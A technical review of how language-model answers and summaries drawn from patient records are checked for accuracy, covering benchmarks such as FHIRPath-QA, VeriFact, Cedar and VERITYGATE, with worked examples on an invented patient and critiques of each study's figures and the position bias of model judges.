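Small models can fail on a short drug list. When Lee and colleagues put a patient's full record in the prompt, models consistently failed because the JSON was too long and too deeply nested. They therefore compared several ways of giving models access to the records. Their benchmark has 2,931 questions based on ones clinicians had asked, with answers from real hospital records. In the simplest setup, a tool fetched all of a patient's resources of one type and the model read them. In another, the model could also write Python code to search what the tool fetched.

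Given the same resources from a single fetch, o4-mini answered 22% of questions correctly by reading them and 33% with code. When it could fetch data several times, it scored 20% by reading and 50% with code. With a single fetch, code raised accuracy from 2% to 20% on questions about observations, which include laboratory results and vital signs, but lowered it from 88% to 55% on questions about hospital visits.

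These figures probably overstate how badly models read. Lee and colleagues limited every model to 32,000 tokens, enough for about 100 resources by their averages, and many patients have thousands of observations. Some of the failures must therefore have happened because the data didn't fit in the prompt.

A model can also write a query that returns only the answer. *FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) compared this method with having the model read the record, using similar records and FHIRPath, the query language of the FHIR standard. For o4-mini, writing queries reduced the average number of tokens used per question from about 630,000 to 1,600, but accuracy hardly changed. On questions in clinical language, it was 33% by reading and 35% by query. GPT-4.1-mini did much better by reading, with 42% accuracy against 25% by query.

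When Frew and colleagues excluded runs that failed outright, reading did better than querying for all three models. But reading failed on records that were too long for the model, so this comparison leaves out its hardest cases. Extra training made more difference than the choice of method. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with queries from 27% to 79% on new wordings of familiar questions, though performance fell on resource types missing from the training data.

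*ESL-Bench* (2026) provides stronger evidence for using databases. It has 10,000 questions about 100 synthetic people with up to five years of daily device data. Agents with a database scored 48 to 58%, while systems that retrieved stored text scored 30 to 38%. The gap was widest on questions that required a comparison or an explanation.

Models also make errors when they write queries. One model had to find a patient's last intravenous prescription up to the end of the previous year. Its query was correct except for the date, which was a year too late, so it returned a prescription from the wrong year. Other query errors came from confusing drugs a doctor had prescribed with drugs a nurse had given.

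A query can also miss data that exists. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model searched for a patient's respiratory rate under its LOINC code, but the hospital used its own code. The model answered that there was no reading that day, although the record had one of 21 breaths per minute at 2 a.m. In another example, the model's program searched the orders for the drug famotidine. The orders contained only pointers to drug names, so the program counted zero prescriptions instead of one.

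A doctor would take both answers as facts about the patient. Software cannot treat every empty result as a mistake, because the record contains nothing relevant for about 24% of the benchmark's questions. A safer answer would include the code that the query searched for.

### Plausible inventions

Researchers had found that models invented evidence when answering from doctors' notes before they tested models on coded records at this scale. *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) asked two open models whether a patient had, or was at risk of, a given condition, and then asked for the evidence. Three radiologists checked that evidence against the notes and found that, on average, 9.4% of it from Flan-T5 and 4.9% from Mistral-Instruct was not there.

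Some of the invented details were ones a radiologist would hope to find. For a patient with suspected chemoradiation necrosis (tissue damage from cancer treatment), Mistral-Instruct reported a history of the condition, though the notes contained none.

How the question was asked strongly affected whether the models wrongly reported a condition. Ahsan and colleagues asked about conditions that the patients in 40 notes did not have. When one prompt requested both a verdict and an explanation, Flan-T5 answered "no" for only 7.5% of the notes. When the researchers asked for the verdict first, and for evidence only after a "yes", both models answered "no" every time.

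The models' confidence separated real from invented evidence with an AUC above 0.9, far better than the confidence measures did on film facts in Li and colleagues' tests. However, the radiologists reviewed only about 320 pieces of evidence, so the AUC is probably based on about two dozen invented pieces from two models that are now old.

Later work on summaries found fairly few errors. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians compared 104 summaries with their source hospital records and judged 97 accurate. The exceptions mostly involved rare illnesses and the timing of events.

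### From a wrong drug list to a treatment

Accuracy rates give every error the same weight, but some errors would alter a patient's care and others would not. Suppose the invented patient had been taking potassium chloride tablets, and a doctor stopped them after the reading of 5.9. A timeline sorted by the date of each order or test would look like this:

```
3 February | stopped | potassium chloride tablets
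2 March    | final   | potassium 5.9 mmol/L, creatinine 1.0 mg/dL
9 March    | final   | potassium 4.1 mmol/L, creatinine 1.4 mg/dL
```

The stopped order comes before the result that explains it. A model that overlooks the word "stopped" could cause harm in four steps:

1. It includes the tablets in a list of current drugs for the patient's discharge from hospital.
2. The doctor checks the latest potassium, sees a normal 4.1, and approves the list.
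3. The patient starts taking the tablets again. Creatinine has risen by 40%, which suggests that the kidneys are now clearing less potassium, so the level may climb past 5.9.
4. The high potassium disturbs the patient's heart rhythm.

A search of the record would not catch this error, because the tablets are in it.

Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, flattened the coded records of real patients in north-west England into Markdown in date order and asked gpt-oss-120b to find problems with each patient's drugs. A clinician reviewed 277 patients and graded the model's errors by their consequences. The model flagged every patient who had a problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who had none, but it got all the problems and the remedy right for only 46.9% of patients.

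The researchers found 178 failures. For each one, a clinician judged what would probably happen if someone followed the model's advice without checking it, on a scale from no harm through mild, moderate and severe harm to death. By that test, errors about the invented patient might rank like this:

| Error | Record | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 4.0 on 9 March | 4.1 | None, since both values are normal |
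| Creatinine rose by 14% | 40% | A doctor may miss a decline in kidney function |
| Potassium was 4.1 on 2 March | 5.9 | A doctor may not see why the tablets were stopped, and restart them |
| Potassium chloride is a current drug | Stopped | The patient may take it again, with possible severe harm |

The type of error does not determine how serious it is. In this case, a 4.0 that the model supplies from memory is harmless even though it is not in the record, but a 4.1 taken from the record and attached to the wrong item is dangerous.

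An error's frequency is also a poor guide to its importance. A study by Asgari and co-workers of almost 13,000 sentences in clinical notes written by models found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. Normand and colleagues point out that the hallucinations were far more likely to be clinically significant. Pator cites the study to argue that reviewers should concentrate on what a model has left out, because omissions are more common, but a reviewer of a drug list needs to look for both omissions and hallucinations.

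The NHS grades come from clinical judgement rather than patient outcomes, and the clinician who reviewed the cases could see the model's answers, which may have influenced the verdicts. The researchers also chose many patients because their drugs looked risky, so the failure rate does not apply to patients in general.

Errors of context, such as applying a standard guideline to a patient it did not suit, outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. Checking every stated value against the record could therefore have caught at most about one failure in seven.

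## Checking clinical text against the patient's record

A false statement in a hospital summary can mislead every doctor who reads it later, even if factual errors are a minority of failures. Checking a summary by hand requires searching the whole record for each statement. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates this search. It splits a text into single statements, finds related facts in the patient's notes, and has a language model judge whether those facts support each statement.

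### One sentence through VeriFact

In their main example, Llama 3.1 70B summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. One sentence was "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means putting a breathing tube into the windpipe. The sentence goes through five steps:

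1. Llama rewrites it as *atomic claims*, which have one subject, one predicate and one object, much like a triple. One claim is that shock made the vasopressors necessary, and the other is that shock was the reason for the intubation.
2. Llama splits the patient's notes in the same way. The software stores the resulting facts with the type and time of the note they came from.
3. For each claim, the software searches for facts with similar meaning or shared words, and another model ranks the results. For the intubation claim, it finds "The patient was intubated for the procedure" and a fact that the tube came out soon afterwards.
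4. Llama reads the claim and the facts and chooses a verdict. Here it chose Not Supported, because the notes give a procedure as the reason for the tube, not shock.
5. The software adds up the verdicts. Of the summary's 30 claims, 27 were Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed.

A search for individual terms would have missed this error, since the patient did have septic shock and did have a breathing tube.

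"Not Supported" covers claims that the record contradicts or only partly supports, while "Not Addressed" covers claims that the record does not mention. VeriFact confused the two in its own example, where it labelled a history of cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease, "Not Supported" because the retrieved facts did not mention it.

### Clinicians' labels

To test the system, Chung and colleagues built VeriFact-BHC from the records of 100 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. BHC stands for "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. Each patient has one such text written by a doctor and one by Llama. The researchers split every text into atomic claims and, separately, into sentences, which gave 13,290 propositions in total. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes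 the final release, which has 13,070.

Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the labels. Three of them judged each proposition without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written it, and the majority decided. In the 478 cases where all three chose different labels, other doctors chose the final label. The table shows how often two clinicians agreed, and how often VeriFact agreed with the final label. In the last column, Not Supported and Not Addressed count as one label.

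| Text | Unit | Two clinicians | VeriFact, three labels | VeriFact, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Llama | Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | 89.3% |
| By Llama | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| By a doctor | Atomic claims | 73.3% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| By a doctor | Sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% | 78.5% |

VeriFact's figures are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of 72 settings compared on the same labels.

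Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but they did not measure the two in the same way. They compared clinicians with each other and VeriFact with the clinicians' majority, which is easier to agree with. When two clinicians outvote a third, two of the three pairs disagree, but only one of the three clinicians disagrees with the majority. Leaving aside three-way splits, clinicians therefore disagree with the majority half as often as with each other. By this estimate, a clinician agrees with the majority on about 94% of atomic claims and 92% of sentences in Llama's texts. These figures are slightly high because each clinician's vote helps form the majority. Even so, VeriFact looks about as good as a clinician on sentences and probably worse on atomic claims.

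The journal version appeared in *NEJM AI* in December 2025 and compared nine judge models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports VeriFact's agreement with clinicians as 93.2%, and again compares this with 88.5% agreement between clinicians.

### How well it catches unsupported claims

Clinicians rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported. Among propositions that at least one clinician had labelled Not Supported, any two clinicians agreed on the label only 31 to 34% of the time. When one of three clinicians dissents, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives a rate of one third. These rates and the number of three-way splits imply that all three clinicians agreed on only about 7% of such propositions. The reference labels are therefore least certain for unsupported claims, which a checker most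 needs to catch.

VeriFact recognised supported claims well but often chose Not Supported where clinicians had chosen Not Addressed. Merging the two labels removes this confusion, but the high agreement on Llama's texts still says little about errors, because nearly all of their claims are true to the record. The published figures allow a rough estimate. Alongside plain agreement $p$, Chung and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance. With two labels it is

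$$\mathrm{AC1}=\frac{p-e}{1-e},\qquad e=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of Supported labels, averaged over VeriFact and the clinicians. For atomic claims from Llama's texts, $p$ is 0.893 and AC1 is 0.88, so $\pi$ is about 0.94. Even allowing for rounding, VeriFact and the clinicians can then have both rejected at most about 3% of the claims, while they disagreed on 10.7%. Of all the claims that either rejected, they agreed on a fifth at best. A program that answered "Supported" every time would probably have agreed with the clinicians about as often as VeriFact did, without catching a single error.

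By the same calculation, VeriFact and the clinicians both rejected more than half of the claims in doctors' texts that either one rejected. Those texts contain many more unsupported claims, mostly because the doctors knew things from ward notes and conversations that MIMIC-III does not include.

### What fails at each step

Splitting a sentence into atomic claims can hide an error in how the sentence links two facts. The prompt for atomic claims includes a sentence about Einstein's Nobel Prize, split into one claim about the reason for the prize and another about the year. If Llama split "Potassium was 4.1 mmol/L on 2 March" the same way, the claims would be "Potassium was 4.1 mmol/L" and "The patient had a potassium test on 2 March". The invented patient's record supports both claims, so the check would miss that the sentence pairs the value with the wrong date.

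Splitting sentences into atomic claims can also create errors. One Llama summary listed several tests and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. An atomic claim from it paired a heart ultrasound with an infection around the eye, which that test cannot detect. Whole sentences avoid such false pairings, but 19.8% of the sentences from doctors' texts were not checkable statements, often because they were fragments or had no clear subject. Only 0.4% of atomic claims from the same texts were not checkable.

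Retrieval mattered more than any other setting. Even a perfect judge will reject a true claim if the search misses the relevant fact. Agreement on atomic claims from Llama's texts rose from 70.9% with five facts per claim to 88.8% with 50, and it was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware could handle. Limiting the search to the current hospital stay lowered agreement to 83.6%.

The judge's verdict can change when the same facts are presented differently. One claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone, an opioid painkiller. The seven retrieved facts included the mix-up and two statements that attributed the confusion to an infection. The verdict was Not Supported when the facts were sorted by relevance, but Supported when they were sorted by time and dated, although the notes record only that he took the pill, not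 that it caused the confusion. The judge ran at a low but nonzero temperature, so the change may be partly due to chance. Overall agreement hardly depended on the order, but equal averages can hide such reversals, as they did for table formats. Model judges are also known to favour answers in certain positions, which the next section covers.

The same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them and judged them, so if it misunderstands a medical term when writing, it may misunderstand it again when judging. The prompt can also introduce mistakes. In one of its examples, the explanation calls a haemoglobin A1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.8% normal, although doctors can diagnose diabetes from 6.5%. The example also shows that the judge applies medical knowledge that is not in the record, so "Supported" is a looser standard than the strict sense of "grounded" in the first section.

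VeriFact treats everything in the record as true. Doctors often copy old text into new notes, so a wrong diagnosis can appear many times and remain in old notes after someone corrects it. A model that summarises those notes may repeat the mistake, and VeriFact will then find plenty of support for it. VeriFact also cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what the summary contains.

The 2026 release of the dataset includes the facts retrieved for each verdict, so researchers can work out whether a mistake came from the search or from the judge.

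### From notes to structured fields

VeriFact's reference facts came only from written notes, and the clinicians who labelled the propositions also worked only from notes. Its agreement rates therefore don't show how well it would check a summary against laboratory tables or drug orders.

Parts of VeriFact's method should be easy to apply to tables. Software could write each row as a dated sentence without needing a model to interpret the record. Each sentence would give the date of the test, whereas VeriFact dates each fact by the note it came from, which may quote an older result.

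Retrieval would probably get harder, because a year of daily potassium tests produces 365 facts that differ only in date and value, and embeddings are poor at telling such facts apart. Fifty facts are also not enough to check a claim like "potassium never rose above 5.0", which depends on every reading.

A database query suits these claims better. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn each claim into a query on the record's tables. To check whether a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the query combines the patient's medication table with a table of general medical knowledge. It finds nitroprusside, a vasodilator, and returns "true". This works even if the word "vasodilator" isn't in the record, but the model has to write the right query.

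### Rules instead of a model judge

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*, from December 2025, replaces the judge with fixed rules. It represents each claim as

$$p=(e,a,v,t)$$

where $e$ is a clinical entity such as a drug or test, $a$ an attribute, $v$ a value and $t$ a time. Software extracts these tuples from the summary and the record, and pairs each summary claim with the record claim whose embedding is most similar. It then applies six checks:

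| Check | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Negation | The summary denies antibiotics that the record shows |
| Implication | The summary mentions pneumonia but no antibiotics |
| Time order | Fever ends before discharge in the summary but not in the record |
| Exclusivity | The patient is on a breathing tube and breathing unaided at the same time |
| Number | Creatinine is 1.2 in the summary and 2.1 in the record |
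| Presence | A key treatment in the record is missing from the summary |

A claim that fails any check counts as Not Supported. The researchers tested the rules on 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries written by a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had trained on MIMIC-III. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Correct label | Checker accepted | Checker rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2,340 | 502 |
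| Not Supported | 288 | 656 |

The checker caught 69% of the unsupported claims, and 43% of its warnings were false alarms. Its accuracy was 79.1%, only four points better than accepting every claim, since 75% of the claims were supported. The paper ranks this above DOSSIER with Claude 2, which scored 78.6%, but does not establish that both systems checked the same claims. The result can't be ranked against VeriFact's agreement rates either, because the summaries and the share of unsupported claims differed.

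The 944 unsupported claims amount to about nine per summary, which is hard to reconcile with the clinicians' review mentioned earlier, where 97 of the 104 summaries were found accurate. In the test of each rule's value, removing the number check reportedly lowered the share of supported claims that the system accepted from 82% to 66%. But a claim that passes six checks also passes any five of them, so removing a check should never make the system accept fewer claims. The reported drop therefore cannot come from the system as described, and it is poor evidence that the number check matters most.

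The clearest benefit of rules is that they give the same verdict every time and show which check failed. The writer's misunderstandings do not affect them, and the presence check tests for omissions, which VeriFact does not. But rules cover only what someone thought to write down, and some are too simple. For example, a truthful summary of viral pneumonia treated without antibiotics would fail the implication check. Extraction is another weakness, with missing times among the common errors. Clinicians reviewed the extracted tuples before the checks, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

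The system could miss the potassium value attached to the wrong date, even though every tuple has a place for time. If the similarity search pairs "4.1 on 2 March" with the record's "4.1 on 9 March", the number check passes because the values match. The time check compares the order of two events, so it may miss a wrong date on a single reading. In a structured table, the lookup by date and test described earlier would catch the error.

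## Checking cited values by rule and by masking

Software can look up a value by date and test only if it can identify which date and test a statement refers to. VeriFact uses a language model to work this out from prose, and that model can also make mistakes. Alternatively, the model that writes the answer can list its evidence in a fixed format, so that an ordinary program can compare each item with the data. Two systems from 2026 do this, one for predictions about children with diabetes and one for explanations of credit card recommendations.

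### Feature, visit and value

Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, describe a system called Cedar. It gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first 18 months of a child's record, divided into three visits, and asks how likely a certain outcome is at 24 months. There are seven outcomes for type 2 diabetes and four for type 1, including high blood pressure and good control of blood sugar. The model writes the probability first, then a table of evidence, then its reasoning. For the invented patient, the table might look like this:

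```
FEATURE    | VISIT   | VALUE | DIRECTION      | IMPORTANCE
Potassium  | 2 March | 5.9   | increases risk | high
Creatinine | 9 March | 1.4   | increases risk | high
```

A program finds the same feature and visit in the record and accepts the citation if

$$|\text{cited}-\text{actual}|\le\max(0.5,\;0.05\,|\text{actual}|)$$

The cited value may differ from the recorded one by up to 0.5 or 5% of the recorded value, whichever is larger. The program deletes any citation that fails this check.

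Over 2,490 predictions, Cedar cited 70,246 values, and the program verified all but four of them (99.994%). When Palacios and colleagues ran Cedar on records from adult intensive care, at least 99.8% of about 2,200 citations passed. These high pass rates fit Nguyen and colleagues' results on single lookups, since the children's records were also short, with 47 features for type 2 diabetes.

The check found few failures. The researchers also tested returning failed citations to the model for correction, with 60 patients for each of three outcomes, but no citation failed, so the correction step never ran. The full system did not predict much better than one plain request to the same model. For type 2 diabetes, both had an average AUROC of 0.81. Cedar's benefit, at least with a strong model, is that it produces a table a doctor can check.

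### A tolerance for each test

How much the 99.994% means depends on the tolerance. The table below shows the rule applied to some wrong citations, mostly for the invented patient's tests on 9 March. The last row is a separate example, a haemoglobin A1c reading.

| Test | Record | Cited | Difference | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 | Fails |
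| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 124 | 88 | 36 | 6.2 | Fails |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Haemoglobin A1c (%) | 6.8 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Passes |

The first two rows contain the same mistake, a value copied from the previous visit. The rule catches it for potassium but not for creatinine, where the mistake hides a 40% rise that might worry a doctor. The third row repeats the creatinine mistake in another unit, and there the rule catches it. The results differ because the rule allows a fixed error of 0.5 for every value below 10, and creatinine is below 10 in one unit and far above 10 in the other.

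This matters for the study because creatinine is one of Cedar's features. A healthy child's creatinine is often around 0.5 mg/dL, so a cited value could be twice the true one and still pass. The last row matters too, because the study defines good blood sugar control as a haemoglobin A1c below 7%, and the rule would accept a cited value on the opposite side of that threshold from the true one.

The four failures are therefore the minimum number of copying errors. The paper doesn't report how many citations matched exactly, which would have shown the true number, but that number is probably small. The 5% limit applies to glucose and blood pressure because their values are large, and glucose in particular often changes by more than 5% between visits. If the model regularly mixed up visits, many citations of these values would have failed.

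Each test and unit needs its own tolerance. For a copied value, half a unit in the last recorded digit is enough, which is 0.05 for a creatinine of 1.4, so 1.40 passes and 1.0 fails. A wider tolerance makes sense only if the model has to round or convert the value, and even then it should be smaller than any change a doctor would act on.

### Whether the cited values mattered

A model could copy 30 correct values from a record and base its prediction on only one of them, or on none. Every citation would pass, because the program only compares the citation with the record. Wallat and colleagues found this in citations of documents and called it post-rationalisation.

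To test for causation, Palacios and colleagues used masking. They removed chosen values from the record, ran the prompt again and measured how far the probability moved. They did this for 110 predictions and calculated two scores:

$$\text{sufficiency}=1-|p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{cited only}}|$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{\text{cited features whose removal moves } p \text{ by at least } 0.10}{\text{all cited features}}$$

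Suppose the model gives the invented patient a 70% risk of kidney disease and cites only potassium and creatinine. With all other values masked, it gives a 66% risk, so sufficiency is 0.96. Masking potassium alone lowers the risk to 68%, and masking creatinine alone lowers it to 55%. Only masking creatinine changes the probability by 0.10 or more, so comprehensiveness is 0.5.

The names come from ERASER, an earlier framework for testing the passages that a model gives as its reasons. ERASER's version of comprehensiveness removes all the evidence at once. Cedar cites about 30 values per patient, and removing them all would leave little of the record, so the researchers removed one feature at a time.

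Average sufficiency was 0.95 for both types of diabetes, but a model that ignored the record and always answered 50% would score a perfect 1. The cited values also made up a large part of each record. By the study's list of features, a child with type 2 diabetes has at most about 100 values over the three visits, and usually fewer because of missing tests. The researchers did not check whether 30 values chosen at random would have reproduced the predictions nearly as well.

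Comprehensiveness was only 0.08 for type 2 diabetes and 0.05 for type 1. Most of the cited values may have little effect on the prediction, or they may overlap, since a child with high glucose at three visits still has two high readings after one is masked. To test these explanations, the researchers masked the values that the model had ranked as most important, first one and then several together. For type 2 diabetes, masking the top value moved the probability by 0.11 on average, and masking the top ten moved it by 0.32, compared with 0.065 for ten random values. This is the study's best evidence that the cited values influence the prediction as a group.

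The masking tests don't show that each row of the table matters. Masking a single citation had a median effect of about 0.01. When Cedar ran the same prompt several times at a higher temperature on the intensive-care records, the probabilities varied by 0.02 to 0.03. Answers vary less at temperature zero, which the masking tests used, but an effect of 0.01 is still too small to show that a value mattered.

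A separate review of 82 cases suggests that much of Cedar's yes-or-no prediction could rest on whether the child already had the outcome at the last visit. The researchers could determine this in 70 cases, and in 64 of those Cedar predicted no change. The other evidence may have helped with the exact probability, because Cedar ranked patients by risk better than a rule that repeats the last known state on six of the seven outcomes for type 2 diabetes.

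In health records, masking a value can also add a misleading clue, because models may draw conclusions from a missing test. Replacing the value with a different plausible one would avoid this.

### Four gates for an explanation

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, checks explanations of a decision that another program has already made. In the test case, an optimiser (a program that calculates the best choice under given rules) picks one to three credit cards for a person's spending habits. A language model then explains the choice as a list of claims. For each claim it declares the type of claim, the evidence records it relies on, and the names and numbers it uses. A program puts these declarations through four tests, called gates:

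1. *Evidence existence*: every cited evidence record must exist in the optimiser's output.
2. *Entity allowlisting*: every cited name, such as a card or a spending category, must be on a list of permitted names.
3. *Number binding*: every cited number must match, character for character, a number on a list drawn from the optimiser's output. The numbers 0 to 3 are always allowed.
4. *Claim-type rules*: some types of claim must cite a particular type of evidence. For example, a claim that one card beats another must cite the record of which card won in that category.

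The system deletes any claim that fails a gate and shows the user the rest. Before deleting claims, it can try to repair them by resending the original prompt to the model with up to ten error messages. Gupta tested three models on 150 combinations of spending profile and goal. "Survival" is the share of claims that passed all four gates, and the other columns are averages per explanation. The numbers of failed claims are calculated from the published figures.

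| Model | Survival before repair | Survival after repair | Passed, before → after | Failed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 → 1.74 | 6.5 → 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 → 3.58 | 6.4 → 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 → 6.67 | 6.6 → 5.6 |

These survival rates look poor beside Cedar's four failures in 70,246, even though both studies used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the difference comes almost entirely from the fourth gate. After repair, between 97% and 100% of each model's failed claims had broken a claim-type rule. The prompt listed the permitted names and numbers but did not explain which type of evidence each type of claim required. In a smaller rerun, 138 of the 139 claims that failed this gate cited evidence, but not of the required type.

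The survival rate therefore mostly measures how well a model guesses a filing rule. Gupta calls the failures rejections, not hallucinations. After repair, Sonnet had one failure in roughly 1,800 claims on the first three gates, which agrees with Cedar's result that this model copies values well when it has to list them.

### What repair changed

One repair pass raised survival by 8.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.2 for Sonnet. Llama's gain of 1.2 points could be due to chance, as could the further 0.8 points that Sonnet gained from a second pass.

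All three models also made fewer claims after repair. Sonnet's explanations had on average one fewer failed claim, but also half a passing claim fewer. Llama lost even more passing claims. Gupta attributes the drop to models abandoning claims they cannot substantiate, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the number of claims that passed every gate also fell.

The way the system chooses between the two versions probably contributes. It keeps whichever list has fewer failed claims, so it favours short lists and would choose an empty list over any list with a failed claim. A better procedure would keep the claims that passed the first time and ask the model to redo only the ones that failed.

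The error messages included the missing rule, for example that a comparison must cite the record of the winning card. Even so, 841 of Sonnet's claims broke a claim-type rule after repair, down from 985 before. Adding the rules to the original prompt would be an easy way to test whether the models cannot follow them or received them too late.

### A number gate that does not bind

Despite its name, the number-binding gate does not tie a number to anything. It checks only that the number occurs somewhere in the data. If the permitted numbers for the invented patient are the four test results, the gate and Cedar's rule make different mistakes:

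| Claim | Record | Cedar's rule | Number gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 4.1 on 2 March | 5.9 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Potassium was 3 on 9 March | 4.1 | Rejects | Accepts |
| Creatinine was 1.0 on 9 March | 1.4 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Potassium was 4.0 on 9 March | 4.1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Potassium was 4.10 on 9 March | 4.1 | Accepts | Rejects |

The gate accepts the misbound 4.1, as a simple search of the record would, and it accepts 3 because small whole numbers always pass. The other gates would not help, because potassium is a permitted name and the cited records exist. Both checks together would still miss the creatinine error and reject the last claim, which is true. A strict numerical comparison at the named test and date judges all five claims correctly.

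The last row is a problem for the gate. In one of Gupta's examples, the gate rejected a claim with the correct amount because the amount was declared as 6000.0 and the list had 6000.00. GPT-4o-mini had 388 number errors before repair, and an unknown share of them were formatting differences like this.

Three people also judged 25 claims against the lists of permitted names and numbers. Their majority verdict matched that of the first three gates only half of the time. The program rejected four claims, mainly because of trailing zeros, that all three people accepted. Gupta argues that the people's disagreements support mechanical checking, because a program always gives the same verdict. But the same verdict can be wrong every time, as it is when the program rejects 6000.0 for its trailing zero. On the fourth gate, a majority agreed with 22 of 25 rejections. That sample contained no accepted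 claims, so it doesn't show how many bad claims the gate lets through.

*Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026), a study of financial records, avoids the formatting problem by comparing complete decimal values and ignoring the commas in large numbers. It also requires each number to appear at the place the model cites. A number in the right place can still have the wrong role, for example if it is for the wrong period or quantity. A rule that checked the wording and units of the evidence accepted two calculations with this fault, and both gave a wrong result. The study therefore also uses a model to judge whether the evidence supports each number's role.

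### Judges that prefer the first answer

Model judges make errors of their own. Gupta asked GPT-4o which of two explanations of the same card recommendation was more useful. One consisted of the claims that had passed all four gates, and the other came from a model given only a brief summary of the result. GPT-4o compared 150 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. It chose the explanation shown first in 83% of the 300 comparisons, and its preference changed with the order in 66% of pairs.

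Together, these two figures imply that the judge's bias was almost entirely toward the first position. In the 34% of pairs with a stable preference, the judge must have chosen each position once, which adds 17 points to the first position's total. The remaining 66 points must come from the unstable pairs, so the judge chose the first explanation both times in practically all of them.

With a bias this strong, the order can decide the outcome of a study. By the published averages, the unchecked explanation would have won about 95% of comparisons if it had always come first and about 29% if it had always come second. When the judge's preference did not change with the order, it favoured the unchecked explanation in about six pairs out of seven. The judge had no access to the optimiser's evidence, so this does not show that the unchecked text was more accurate. A full explanation may also read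 better than the claims left after filtering.

Other judges are biased to different degrees. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 models and measures bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the first answer. The values range from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B and are generally lower for frontier models. On that scale, GPT-4o's 83% would be 0.33, worse than any of the 21, although the tasks were different.

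The direction of the bias can also change from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which tested GPT-4o-mini, the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of texts, the same model's verdict depended on the order in 329 cases, and it favoured the later summary in 273 of them and the earlier one in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the later summary even more consistently. A correction worked out on one task could therefore make the bias worse on another.

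Running each comparison in both orders is safer. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference answer on 47 to 51% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, while stable verdicts matched it on 60 to 69%. A verdict that changes should therefore count as no verdict, but stable verdicts are still often wrong.

These experiments all compare two answers. A judge that checks one claim against a record can't be biased toward the first answer, but the order of the evidence can still affect its verdict. For example, VeriFact's verdict about the sleeping pill changed after the facts were put in chronological order. The remedy is again to shuffle the evidence and check whether the verdict stays the same.

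### Errors that pass both checks

Both systems start from what the model declared, so neither can detect an omission. If Cedar's table for the invented patient listed the potassium of 4.1 and left out the 5.9, every citation would pass. Masking could reveal the omission only if the model had used the 5.9 without citing it, because removing the uncited values would then change its prediction. If the model had not used the 5.9, the prediction would stay the same and sufficiency would be high.

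VERITYGATE can even create omissions. Suppose a model writes "Potassium is now normal at 4.1" and "It was 5.90 a week earlier". The number gate would delete the second claim because of the extra zero, and the doctor would read only the reassuring one. After repair, 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims left.

Misleading emphasis is just as hard to detect by rule. Two specialists in childhood diabetes, who both co-wrote the Cedar study, read 63 of its evidence tables with the reasoning but without the probability, and named the prediction that each table supported. They agreed with Cedar about nine times in ten. Cedar had been wrong in 31 of these cases, and in 24 of them both specialists made the same wrong prediction. Palacios and colleagues conclude that the errors cannot be detected from the evidence Cedar cites. The specialists never had the full records, so the test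 doesn't show whether a different selection of evidence would have led them to the right answer. A different selection might often not have helped, because most of the errors in the separate review involved children whose condition changed after the last visit.

Cedar's program checks the feature, visit and value, but not the direction, the importance or the reasoning that follows the table. The direction column was ambiguous. For a good outcome, such as coming off insulin, Cedar used "increases risk" for evidence that made the outcome *less* likely, so a reader could take a correct value as support for the opposite conclusion.

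In VERITYGATE, a model can avoid the checks by declaring nothing. Two of the six claim types have no evidence rule, so a claim of either type with empty lists would pass all four gates whatever its text contained. One claim in the human study mentioned "general purchases", which was not a permitted name. It passed because the model had not declared the phrase, but all three people rejected it.

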